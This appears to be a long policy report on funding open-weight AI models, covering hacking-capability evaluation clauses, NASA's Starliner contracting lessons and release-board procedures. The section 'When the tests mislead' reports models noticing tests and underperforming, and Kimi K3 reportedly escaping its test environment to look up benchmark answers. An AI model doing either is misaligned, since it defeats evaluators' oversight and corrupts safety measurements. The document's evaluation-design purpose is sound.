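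GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI had it build a working attack without saying that the purpose was malicious. CAISI did not test any version with the built-in safeguards removed, and it warns that its refusal results show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts. An agency that asked only for "a CAISI evaluation" might therefore get a good test of the published model but no test of modified versions, so the agreement has to ask for those explicitly.

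CAISI tested GLM-5.2 after its release, but evaluators can also test a model before its weights are published. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American closed models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so this does not mean that K3 could break into a well-run company.

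The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the tests the two institutes could run. They based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on a single test with 41 tasks, which left a wide margin of error. A funded developer could avoid this limit by giving the evaluator the weights.

CAISI's capacity is another concern. Early in 2026 it was looking for companies to host open-weight models for its evaluations and hoped to award a contract by the middle of the year, Hansen reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST published a statement from the commerce secretary saying the report showed that "American AI dominates". This promotional role may make it harder for the department to announce that an American model is dangerous. Private firms can do some of the work. Irregular's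 *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 more reliable over long hacking sessions than the open models the firm had tested before. How any evaluator is paid, public or private, affects its independence.

An agency could use a federal standard instead of writing its own, but as of early December 2026 it was unclear whether the government had issued one that covers open-weight models. NSPM-11, a national security memorandum the White House issued in June, calls for standard methods of testing AI systems and a place to test them, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* predicts that the memorandum's principles will become requirements in government contracts. In August samsearch,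 which sells software to government contractors, reported that evaluation standards covering open-weight models were due in September and October.

Even a finished standard would probably cover only part of what the agency needs. The passage of the memorandum quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* requires tests of confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. These qualities protect the government as a user of the model, but a model could have all of them and still help a criminal who downloads it.

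### Turning a test into a contract term

The agency should write a separate clause for each serious danger. The clause below covers hacking, and its numbers are examples. Experts on each danger should set the real numbers.

> This evaluation covers the danger that the model, after others have modified it, helps people break into computer systems. The developer gives the evaluator the final weights and its training software. The evaluator tests the model that the developer intends to publish and at least two retrained copies, one that no longer refuses requests and one that is as good at hacking as the evaluator can make it. The evaluator may spend up to $1 million on computing to make these copies. Each version gets three attempts at each of 300 tasks that the developer has not seen, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves. Each version also makes ten attempts at a simulated attack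 on a company network. On the day testing starts, the evaluator chooses the two open-weight models it considers best at hacking, then retrains and tests them in the same way, with the same budget for each. The evaluator takes the best score of any version of the developer's model, subtracts the best score of any version of these comparison models, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference. The result is "clear" if the whole interval lies below 10 points, "over the limit" if it all lies above 10 points, and "uncertain" otherwise. Whatever the scores, the result is "over the limit" if a version of the developer's model completes the simulated attack at least five times in ten and no version of a comparison model does. If the result is uncertain, the evaluator gives the best version on each side 300 more tasks and recalculates with all 600. A result that is still uncertain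 counts as over the limit. The evaluator sends its full results to the developer, the funder and whoever makes the release decision. The developer may not publish or share the weights before that decision, and nobody may approve the release of a model that is over the limit. The developer may change the model and pay for one new evaluation. The developer earns the fourth payment when the evaluator delivers its report, whatever the result.

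Item 4 compares the model only with other open-weight models, since an attacker could use those without supervision. The evaluator retrains these other models too, which OpenAI did not do. If retraining them is too expensive, the evaluator can compare the developer's retrained model with unmodified rivals, but this will make the developer's model look more dangerous than it is.

The rule for uncertain results matters because of the size of the errors. Suppose that the developer's model and the best comparison model each solve about half of the 300 tasks. The margin of error for the difference between them is then about 8 points. If the developer's model scores 3 points higher, the interval runs from −5 to 11, and the result is uncertain. With 600 tasks the margin falls to just under 6 points, so if the difference is still 3 points, the model is clear. (This treats the two scores as independent.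 Since both models attempt the same tasks, the real margin would usually be smaller.)

Under these assumptions, a model that is really no better at hacking than its rival has more than a 90% chance of being cleared, while one that is really 10 points better has about a 4% chance. With only 41 tasks, the margin of error would be about 22 points, and a model would have to score at least 12 points below its rival to be cleared. Changes in the setup can also shift scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a test of building attacks when CAISI assessed it, and 24% on the same test in the assessment of K3 later in July. This is another reason to test all the models together instead of using published scores.

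An uncertain result counts against the developer because publication is irreversible. If it counted in the developer's favour, the developer would gain from a small or badly run test. Some harmless models will fail under this rule, but the agency can reduce their number by paying for more test tasks.

The 10-point margin is generous. In Moonshot's test, the unfiltered Kimi scored 4.8 points higher than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. With that difference, Moonshot could probably have published the version it held back under this clause, unless the results of the simulated attack had prevented it. But with no margin, a model exactly as good as its rival would almost never pass, because the evaluator would have to show that it was worse. Halving the margin with the same confidence would require four times as many tasks, so a stricter limit costs more to test and is also inconvenient for the developer.

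### When the tests mislead

A model may recognise that it is being tested from clues such as an invented company name or a network on which nobody seems to work. It may then refuse more often than it would in real use, or perform below its true ability. Retraining helps with both problems, because the evaluator can train the refusals out and reward successful attacks. If a small amount of training produces a surprisingly large improvement, the model may have been underperforming. The contract can require the evaluator to use realistic tasks, keep full records and read a sample of the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test. If these signs are common, the evaluator should rewrite the tasks and run them again, and if the signs persist, report the result as uncertain. Reading the reasoning won't catch a model that notices the test without writing about it.

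Models also cheat on evaluations. Constantin reports that in August Kimi K3 escaped from its closed test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Wallace and colleagues expected similar cheating, so they blocked websites with solutions to their challenges and saw no cheating. Cheating on a test of hacking ability makes a model look more dangerous than its honest score would. The evaluator should remove answers obtained by cheating from the score but report how the model got them, since breaking out of a test environment is itself a form of hacking.

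A developer that knows which safety tests it will face can prepare its model to get the low scores it wants. In the biology research, O'Brien and colleagues drew up their list of suspicious terms from documents that came with the test they later used. This was reasonable, because they wanted to find out whether filtering could work at all. But a developer under contract could remove only the material that a known test covers and leave in related material that is equally dangerous. The test also had a cruder flaw. Always choosing the longest of the four answers to each question gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers had to discard many questions before they could trust the results.

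Secret tests are harder to prepare for. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, although the two were almost level on a public test of science questions. The tests measure different skills, so preparation may explain only part of the gap. Before developers sign, the funding agency can tell them the danger being tested, the type of task, the scoring and the limit, and give them some practice tasks. The evaluator should write new tasks for the evaluation. If a developer thinks the tasks were unfair, an independent expert can inspect them and keep them confidential.

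No list of clauses will cover every danger. OpenAI tracked three kinds of severe risk in 2025 but left one of them, AI that improves itself, out of its worst-case study because it thought the model was nowhere near dangerous in that respect. That was a reasonable way to save effort, but a contract signed today may govern a model finished two years from now. The agency could reserve 12 of the evaluator's 60 days for dangers the contract doesn't name. Nobody can set a limit in advance for an unknown danger, so whoever makes the release decision should treat the findings as evidence rather than as grounds for an automatic ban.

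The hardest problem is that scientists do not agree on how much ability is too much. OpenAI defines its "High" level in words, and most of its tests substitute harmless tasks for dangerous ones. The retrained gpt-oss beat the expert baseline at answering long questions about biological threats but fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. These scores don't show whether the model would help a novice, because that depends on which of these skills the novice lacks.

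The funder can avoid part of this question by asking only what a new model adds to those already public, but small additions accumulate. If five developers in turn each publish a model 9 points better at hacking than the last, the total rise is 45 points, yet each can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. The simulated attack in item 5 is meant to measure absolute risk, but its limit stops applying once somebody else publishes a model that can complete the attack five times in ten. If an agency kept the limit in force after that, it would be holding back its own developer's model while attackers used the other one.

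Any limit is partly a guess, so the agency should ask several experts for estimates and publish the reasons for its choice. It should do both before it selects a developer, because afterward everyone involved will know whose model a change in the limit would help.

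## How earlier programs tied payment to safety approval

NASA tried to combine fixed prices with strict safety approval in its Commercial Crew Program. The program pays SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts to the International Space Station in spacecraft that NASA must first certify as safe. SpaceX has flown crews since 2020. Boeing's spacecraft temporarily lost control near the station in 2024 with two astronauts aboard, and by June 2026 NASA had still not certified it. Both companies worked under the same kind of contract, so comparing their records helps separate the effects of the contract from the effects of what the companies and NASA did.

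### Why NASA switched from agreements to contracts

The program began in 2010 with the same flexible agreements as COTS, the cargo program. According to *NASA's Commercial Crew Program* (2016), an audit by the agency's inspector general, NASA divided $50 million among five companies and then $315.5 million among four. In the next round it promised Boeing $480 million, SpaceX $460 million and a third company, Sierra Nevada, $227.5 million to continue designing complete systems. Each company chose its own design and wrote its own requirements for passing the main design review, though NASA had to agree to them.

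NASA had already published detailed safety requirements in December 2011, based on those for earlier craft such as the space shuttle. But under the agreements it could offer these only as information, because imposing them would have turned the program into a purchase, which requires a procurement contract. GAO explains that the first two rounds avoided this problem because they paid for designs and parts, not for a complete system to carry NASA's crews.

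The agreements also limited what NASA's engineers could say. A later NASA investigation, quoted in Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner*, found that "NASA teams were prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases". When they did give feedback, they could not insist that the company act on it.

NASA signed its first contracts in December 2012, paying the three companies nearly $30 million in total to plan how they would prove their systems safe. The main contracts followed in September 2014, worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. NASA could now impose its requirements, but Boeing had already been working on its spacecraft for four years. An agency that funded an open model under a loose agreement and added safety conditions later would have the same difficulty, because the developer would already have chosen its training data.

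### What the companies had to prove

GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018) describes three parts of each contract. The company developed its system and got it certified for a fixed price. NASA ordered each later flight separately, also at a fixed price. NASA could also order up to $150 million of extra studies and tests from each company, and by April 2018 it had used this option to buy parachute tests for about $27 million from Boeing and $34 million from SpaceX. This was a sensible way to pay for unforeseen tests, since the companies did not have to cover them out of their fixed prices. The development price could still rise when NASA changed its requirements, and by the same date such changes had added $191 million to Boeing's price and $91 million to SpaceX's.

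To get its system certified, a company sent NASA evidence that it met each requirement. It also wrote hazard reports, which described each danger to the crew, its possible causes and what the company had done about it. A company that could not meet a requirement could ask NASA to change or waive it. A design review then checked, among other things, whether the spacecraft could safely approach the station, dock and leave. Two test flights followed, one without a crew and one with two test pilots. NASA studied the results before deciding whether to certify the system for regular flights.

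The test pilots therefore flew in a spacecraft that NASA had not yet certified. This is normal for a test flight, but it meant NASA had to make a safety decision with less evidence before making the final one.

NASA paid for development by milestone, and the safety work fell behind the milestones. NASA aimed to review each hazard report within eight weeks, but the companies told the inspector general that reviews could take six months. NASA's outside safety panel warned that design was going ahead without completed hazard analyses. By June 2016 Boeing had finished 15 of its 34 milestones, which entitled it to as much as $1.067 billion, a quarter of the contract's value. If NASA rejected something at that stage, Boeing might have to redesign parts it had already built.

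The contracts also limited the chance that a flight would kill or permanently disable an astronaut to 1 in 270. Nobody can check this by flying, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 800 flights in a row without such a death or injury. A spacecraft that killed its crew one time in five would still have a 7% chance of completing a dozen flights safely. Engineers therefore have to estimate how often each part will fail and which failures would endanger the crew.

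GAO found that officials in different parts of NASA calculated this differently and could get different results, so it asked NASA to settle on a method. According to GAO's later update, the program documented that Boeing met the limit in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020. Four months after Boeing met it, the company's spacecraft went into the wrong orbit on its first test flight. One failure does not disprove such an estimate, especially as nobody was hurt, but the estimate covers only the failures that the analysts thought of.

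### Crew Dragon and Starliner

The table compares SpaceX's Crew Dragon spacecraft with Boeing's Starliner. The certification dates and number of flights come from GAO and from NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, which summarises a June 2026 audit.

| | Crew Dragon | Starliner |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the 2014 contract | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
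| Planned certification | 2017 | 2017 |
| Actual certification | November 2020 | 2027 at the earliest |
| Crewed missions since certification, by June 2026 | 12 | None |

SpaceX was three years late and had problems too. For example, it changed its landing method and then worried that the capsule would take on too much water at sea. Boeing's problems lasted much longer. *Message from Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026), a letter from NASA's administrator to his staff, describes them flight by flight. In December 2019, a clock error made the uncrewed Starliner fire its thrusters too often and use much of its fuel, and ten thrusters failed. In August 2021, 13 of its 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut during the countdown to a second test. When that test took place in May 2022, three thrusters failed.

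On 5 June 2024 Starliner took off with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard, for a trip of eight to 14 days. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed. The spacecraft could no longer move forward and had trouble controlling which way it pointed. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA's investigators thought turning back could have been even more dangerous.

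NASA eventually decided to bring Starliner home empty. Another thruster failed during the descent in September, which left a single thruster to control movement in one direction. If that thruster had also failed with people aboard, they would have died. Wilmore and Williams came home in a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

The fixed price protected NASA from most of the cost. Boeing has recorded losses of about $2 billion on the program since 2016, as Roulette reported for Reuters. In 2025 NASA cut the value of the contract to $3.7 billion and the number of planned flights from six to four. But the incident still cost the government money. NASA's most serious class of accident includes any that costs at least $2 million, and Isaacman said this one exceeded that threshold a hundredfold, which would be about $200 million, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap,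 Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

### What NASA could see, and what it accepted

NASA had broad formal access to the companies' work. Some of its staff were based at the companies' sites, and others could look up designs, test results and lists of risks from their own offices. NASA could also attend the companies' review meetings and run its own tests in the riskiest areas. In 2017 GAO judged that the program had a high level of visibility into both systems.

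NASA's investigators reached a very different conclusion about the 2024 flight. They blamed a "hands-off" approach at the start of the program, which left NASA knowing too little about Starliner to accept it. They also blamed poor engineering management at Boeing and NASA's strong desire to have two companies that could carry crews. Isaacman accepted these findings and called NASA's "limited-touch" management a root cause. He is not neutral, since he flew twice on Crew Dragon as a private customer and has long criticised Boeing. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, a month before he took office.

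The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish access to a company's records from understanding of its product. NASA's specialists could not read everything, so they concentrated on what they thought was riskiest. According to the inspector general, they were also too confident in Boeing because it had long experience and was using parts that had flown before. NASA had a limited right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator but did not use that right, so it never fully analysed the failures in those simulations. An evaluator with complete access to a developer's training records could make the same mistake if it had too few people to study them.

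More seriously, NASA had noticed some of the danger. Even before the 2019 flight, tests had shown that Starliner's thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for, and NASA agreed to fly the crew without resolving this. After the earlier failures, engineers had often stopped investigating once they found an immediate cause, which was sometimes the wrong one. According to SpaceQ (2026), the approval process also failed to catch that Starliner couldn't leave orbit after two faults in its propulsion system, as it was supposed to. It had lacked this ability since early in its development, but nobody identified the flaw until the preparations for the crewed flight.

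So strict requirements did not fail here because they were too weak. NASA had written them down, but it did not always check them, and it accepted some risks without understanding them. Several pressures made this more likely:

- Officials worried that Boeing would leave the program, Roulette reports, and this made them reluctant to challenge its interpretation of the evidence.
- Witnesses told the investigators that the program's managers seemed to believe they could succeed only if Starliner launched.
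- In the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch, so there was rarely a good time to begin a long investigation.
- Some engineers felt that they had to prove Starliner unsafe, although it was Boeing's job to prove it safe.

The burden of proof matters especially for an open model because nobody can prove that strangers will be unable to misuse it. Under the hacking clause, an uncertain result counts as "over the limit", which is meant to keep that burden on the developer. This would not have been enough in NASA's case, where people argued more about what the evidence meant than about what the rule required.

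NASA was also slow to use its control over payments. Besides paying Boeing extra to reduce delays, it approved work on later Starliner flights before it knew whether they would take place. The inspector general questioned $127.9 million of these payments and recommended that NASA withhold further ones until it had certified Starliner. The contract already allowed this, as the passage Zimmerman quotes in *NASA's IG* shows. Howell (2026) reports in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* that NASA accepted this recommendation and five others.

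### What a fixed price rewards

Economists have a general reason to expect trouble from fixed prices. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, considered services whose quality a contract can describe only in part, mainly prisons. A private contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to cut costs even when this harms quality in ways the contract does not cover. A prison company might hire cheaper, less experienced guards. The contractor also has a reason to look for real improvements, so this is not an argument against private contracts in general. It is strongest where cost cutting can do a lot of hidden damage.

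Suppose a company is building a machine for a fixed price and could run an extra $5 million test that would reduce the chance of a serious accident from 4% to 1%. An accident would cost $400 million, of which the company would bear $50 million. The test would prevent an average of $12 million in damage, more than twice what it costs, but it would save the company only $1.5 million, so the company will skip it unless the contract requires it. The company would choose to run the test only if an accident would cost it at least $167 million. If the government repaid the company's costs, the company would have no reason to skip the test, but it would also have little reason to avoid useless tests.

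*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies the related problem of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A large reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers paid for their pupils' test scores may spend less time on curiosity or clear speech. When the unmeasured tasks matter a lot, the employer may do better to offer a weaker reward, or even a flat salary.

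Starliner fits this theory only partly. Boeing was paying for its own overruns, so each additional thruster test reduced its profit, and the investigators found that it had tested the thrusters inadequately. But SpaceX had the same type of contract and less money, and its spacecraft works. The evidence does not show that Boeing skipped tests to save money, so it may have made honest mistakes. If it did skip them for that reason, it saved very little compared with its later losses.

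The contract also covered much of what went wrong. NASA required Boeing to show that its parts worked in the conditions they would face, and that the spacecraft could survive two faults on its way out of orbit. This still fits the theory if a requirement that nobody enforces counts as missing from the contract. Adding clauses therefore helps an agency only if it also pays for people who can check that they are met.

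There is also a good argument for fixed prices. Kim and Mangiuca (2026), in *Perfecting Public-Private Partnerships*, a study for the commercial space industry's trade association, point out that a company that both builds and operates a system has a reason to design it well, because it pays for later problems. SpaceX wants to fly Crew Dragon many times, and a fatal accident would cost it future business. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't run most of the copies, so other people suffer most of the consequences of its mistakes. Kim and Mangiuca also say that fixed prices work best when requirements are clear and stable, which is not yet true of AI safety requirements.

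An agency funding an open model can measure its programming ability much more easily than its safety after modification. If the agency pays a bonus for each extra point on a programming test, it should expect the developer to put its best people on programming and fewer people on safety. The example schedule given earlier creates less of this pressure because it pays the same amount for any score above the threshold. It also pays separately for the safety evaluations. The developer may still spend less on precautions that the evaluator doesn't test, such as investigating a strange training result that doesn't affect the final scores.

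### When the approver is not the buyer

The NASA program that wanted Starliner to succeed also collected the evidence about its safety and recommended whether to certify it. In 2018, GAO found that one safety official worked for the program and was also supposed to check it independently. NASA gave the two jobs to different people that July. This was an improvement, but six years later the program's need for a second spacecraft still influenced the debate about whether the crew could return safely in Starliner.

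The American government divides the work differently when it buys vaccines. One part of the health department places the order, and another part, the FDA, decides whether anyone may use the product. VaxGen, for example, had a fixed-price contract for an anthrax vaccine. Like Boeing, it had to pay for extra testing itself, so it had a reason to do as little as possible. But when the FDA stopped VaxGen's next trial, the officials who had ordered the vaccine could not overrule that decision.

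That protected patients but left the government without the vaccine it had ordered. In 2020 the government kept the same division when it bought Covid-19 vaccines, but it ordered from several companies before anyone knew which vaccines would work. An approver can more easily reject a product when there are alternatives.

NASA could send Starliner home without its crew because Crew Dragon was available. But NASA had been more willing to launch Starliner because it was determined to have a second spacecraft. An agency that funds three open models may likewise find it easier to hold one back, if it hasn't promised to publish all three.

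### What an AI evaluator would lack

Both NASA and the FDA started with standards that companies broadly understood. NASA could adapt its shuttle rules, and the FDA knew what kind of trial would show that a vaccine worked. The standards were imperfect, as the disagreements over the 1-in-270 limit and VaxGen's late questions about testing show, but Boeing knew years in advance that its spacecraft had to survive two faults. Experts have not agreed on how much help with hacking a model may give after someone has retrained it, so AI developers have no standard for this to consult.

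The approvers also had long records to learn from. Engineers have tested valves, parachutes and rocket engines for decades and know many of the ways they can fail, yet they still misunderstood Starliner's thrusters. AI evaluators have a few years of evidence, mostly about models that have since been replaced by more capable ones. They also have to predict the behaviour of people who are looking for weaknesses, a problem NASA did not face when it tested thrusters.

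Finally, NASA and the FDA had legal power over how people used the product. NASA could keep its astronauts off Starliner no matter how much Boeing had spent, and Isaacman has said no crew will fly on it again until the causes are understood and fixed. A vaccine maker generally needs the FDA's permission to sell its product in the United States, even if it gives up its government contract. No American agency has similar authority over the release of open-weight models, so an evaluator can block a release only if the developer has agreed to let it.

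## Making the release decision

After 60 days of testing, the evaluator has a rough idea of how dangerous the model could become, and somebody has to decide whether the developer may publish the weights. The funding agency can control that decision only if the developer has agreed to let it, and it can't count on the rest of the federal government to decide instead.

### The federal review of new models

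Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are powerful enough. The May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. Both versions made the review voluntary and ruled out a mandatory licence.

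The administration still affected two releases that month. It temporarily revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable because of security fears, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recounts. It also pressured OpenAI, which at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the normal procedure, according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm.

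Both of those were closed models. The White House finished a detailed framework for the reviews at the end of July and previewed it to selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited people briefed at those meetings, who said the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Various officials would carry out the reviews, with no single office in charge. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) noted that the exemption reportedly applied to open-weight models from American companies. Fortune (2026) reported that some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

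The exemption may not have lasted. At the preview, officials told the industry they were considering adding open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include them once they matched the leading models. The government appears not to have confirmed this by early December.

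Outsiders can't check, because the text is still secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September to obtain it. Its *Complaint* (2026) accuses the government of deciding "which models may be released, when, and to whom" almost entirely in secret. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, saying disclosure could gravely damage national security. The accord that six large AI companies signed with President Trump in September doesn't seem to settle the matter either. It deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

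A funded developer therefore can't know whether the government will review its model, or by what standard. The agency needs its own release review, and it should publish the rules before anyone signs. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies have read the federal rules, and a milestone program would be looking for developers among the rest. If the federal review comes to cover open-weight models, the developer can go through both reviews at the same time, and the agency can use the federal results as evidence.

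### From the evidence file to a decision

The agreement should name the body that decides. This could be a release board of five people who know about hacking, biology, machine learning and the needs of the model's likely users. None of them should work for the developer or for the office that runs the program, since NASA's crew program showed what can happen when the office that wants a product also recommends its approval. With numbers chosen only as an example, the procedure might run as follows:

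1. On day 0 the developer gives the evaluator the final weights and sends the board an evidence file.
2. By day 60 the evaluator sends its full results to the board, the funder and the developer.
3. By day 70 the developer replies in writing and points out any errors of fact.
4. By day 90 the board decides. Every member signs the decision, and the board gives its reasons.
5. If the board allows publication, the developer waits another ten days in case the evaluator objects. If the board refuses, the developer has 20 days to appeal, and three experts who took no part in the decision have 30 days to rule.

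The evidence file contains the developer's own safety tests, including those with bad results, its data record, and a list of known faults. It should also list the dangers nobody has tested for, because a long file can look complete when it isn't. The developer includes a hash, a short code that is calculated from the weights and changes if any of them is altered. On the day of publication, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the developer has released the version the evaluator tested.

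Under the hacking clause, nobody may approve the release of a model that is over the limit, so the board can't weigh a dangerous ability against the model's usefulness. A model that is clear on every named danger can still worry the board, because the evaluator also looks for dangers that the agreement doesn't name. In that case the board has to weigh the evidence, and its written reasons matter most. They should identify the danger, compare the model with those already public and state what would change the board's mind. A developer can act on "the model finds flaws in hospital software that no public model finds" but not on "national security concerns".

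If the board misses its deadline, one solution is to keep the weights private but have the agency make the fifth payment on day 90 anyway, plus a daily sum for as long as the developer waits. After 30 days, the head of the agency would have to explain the delay in public. The weights would stay private because otherwise a dangerous model could be published just because the board was short of staff. The payments and the public explanation would discourage the board from avoiding difficult decisions by postponing them.

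Even without delays, the procedure is slow for this field. A model that equalled the best open model on day 0 might well fall behind by day 100. The evaluator can save time by practising on checkpoints during training, so its tasks and retraining methods are ready when the final weights arrive. The agency should not shorten the tests to save time.

An appeal should deal with mistakes, such as a faulty task or a comparison model that the evaluator set up badly. If the experts find one, they order the evaluator to repeat that test and the board to decide again. They should not replace the board's judgement with their own, or every developer would appeal in the hope of a more lenient decision. The weights stay private during the appeal. Only the developer has a financial reason to appeal, so the evaluator needs its ten days to object to an approval, after which nobody can undo it.

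### Four possible decisions

The board could choose among four decisions, because a choice between publishing and not publishing would be too crude. In 2024 the NTIA's *Recommendations*, advice from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, described ways to restrict a model without banning it, such as letting the public use it only on its developer's servers. The NTIA did not think there was enough evidence at the time to justify restricting open weights, but it wanted the government to be ready to do so.

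| Decision | When it fits | Who can use the model | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | The model is clear on every named danger and the evaluator found nothing else serious | Anyone | The developer reports and corrects faults for a year |
| Delay for repair | The model is over a limit, and the developer has a credible plan to remove the ability | The developer and the evaluator | One new evaluation and a new decision |
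| Vetted users first | The model is clear, but defenders need time to fix weaknesses it can find | Approved users, on the developer's servers | Publication on a fixed date, unless new evidence appears |
| No publication | The model is over a limit and cannot be repaired, or has another serious danger | The developer, and approved defenders if the board agrees | A new review every six months |

A repair has to remove the dangerous ability. Teaching the model to refuse more requests would not help, because the evaluator trains the refusals out before testing. The developer would probably have to return to an earlier checkpoint and continue training on filtered data. Filtering data late in training did little for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the board should ask for evidence from a small trial before it agrees to wait for a repair.

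Early access for vetted users gives defenders the head start Fist recommends for repairing widely used software. The June order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs. If the model is open-weight, the vetted users must not receive the weights, since one careless hospital or dishonest contractor could leak them and end the head start.

The agency should publish the criteria for vetting and let anyone apply. Bot Mutiny reports that the government says it drew up its own lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. This was quick, but it presumably favours organisations that already buy from the leading companies. The volunteers who maintain a free software library may need early access more than a bank does, and they are less likely to be on such a list.

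A refusal should not be permanent, because keeping a model private protects nobody once another company has published an equally dangerous one. The board should review each refusal after six months, or earlier if the developer shows that a comparable model has appeared.

### What the agency may do with a withheld model

If the developer publishes the weights, the agency can download them like anyone else. It needs special rights only if the model stays private, because the public has paid half the cost but can't use the model. The agency should at least keep the data record and the test results, which may help the next developer avoid the same danger.

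The agency could also arrange for public hospitals and other defenders to use the model on the developer's servers. That is closer to buying a service than to supporting a public purpose, so the agency should sign a separate contract for it, as NASA did for cargo deliveries. Owning the weights would be worse than renting access, because it would make the original agreement look like a purchase and create another copy that somebody could steal.

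The NSA has a conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign computers as part of its work, and it might value a model that is good at hacking most when nobody else has it. An organisation that would gain from keeping a model private should be able to give the board evidence, but should not have a seat on it.

The agreement also has to cover bankruptcy. A withheld model could end up at auction, as Rocketplane Kistler's assets did, and the buyer might not consider itself bound by the developer's promise not to publish. The agency could hold a legal claim on the weights that lets it have them deleted or approve the buyer.

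### Why payment must not depend on publication

In the $200 million example, each successful team earns the full $100 million whether or not it publishes its model. The team knows more about its model than the evaluator does, and paying it to publish would give it another reason to hide what it knows.

When the team signed, it had to expect $100 million from other sources to break even. Suppose that competition has since reduced the value of releasing the model to $50 million, and that a withheld model is worth $10 million because the team can still use it in its own work. The team has found a danger that the evaluator hasn't noticed. If it reports the danger, the board will withhold the model and the team will gain $10 million. If it keeps quiet, it will gain $50 million, but with probability q the danger will come to light and cost it L million in repayments, damages and lost business.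 The public payments are the same in both cases, so they drop out of the comparison. Honesty pays when

10 ≥ 50 − qL, which means qL ≥ 40.

If the danger has a one in four chance of coming to light, the penalty L must be at least $160 million, which is more than the $100 million of public money the team received. If the only penalty is repaying that money, the chance of discovery q must be at least 0.4. That seems high, because criminals rarely explain which model helped them, and even if investigators found out, they would still have to prove that the developer had known about the danger.

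If the agency paid the last $25 million only on release, the team would gain $65 million by keeping quiet instead of $40 million. With repayment as the only penalty, q would have to reach 0.65. If release were also still worth the $100 million the team had hoped for, the gain would be $115 million, and repayment could not deter the team even if discovery were certain.

Raising the penalty has limits. A start-up that has spent all its money on training can't repay $100 million, let alone $160 million. The threat of bankruptcy will hardly deter it if it will go bankrupt anyway without a release. A rich company could pay the penalty, but might refuse to sign an agreement that included it. Either way, the penalty comes after the weights are public, when it can no longer prevent harm.

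Independent testing works better because it can expose the danger before release. Suppose that a team that hides a known danger loses the full $100 million whenever anyone discovers it, before or after publication, and that the chance of discovery after publication is still one in four. Let p be the chance that the evaluator finds the danger before release. If the evaluator finds it, the team ends up $100 million worse off than if it had been honest. If the evaluator misses it, the team gains $40 million but has a one in four chance of losing $100 million, which leaves it $15 million better off on average. The team therefore does at least as well by being honest when 100p is at least 15(1 − p), or when p is at least about 13%. Even an evaluator with only that chance of finding the danger can do as much to keep the team honest as an extra $60 million in penalties.

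The evaluator also helps when a team is too optimistic or too desperate to care about penalties. If the evaluator has a 60% chance of finding the danger, it will still stop most such releases. It can also find dangers that the team doesn't know about and so can't report, whatever the penalty. Penalties can even backfire if the agency punishes teams only for hiding dangers they know about, because a careful lawyer may then advise a team not to look for any. Listing untested dangers in the evidence file helps guard against this, but giving the evaluator enough time and money to look for itself is a better defence.

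The agency can also reduce the penalty needed to deter dishonesty by paying for supervised use of a withheld model. If it paid $20 million, the withheld model would be worth $30 million to the team instead of $10 million. At q = 0.25, the necessary penalty would fall from $160 million to $80 million, which is less than the public money the team has received.

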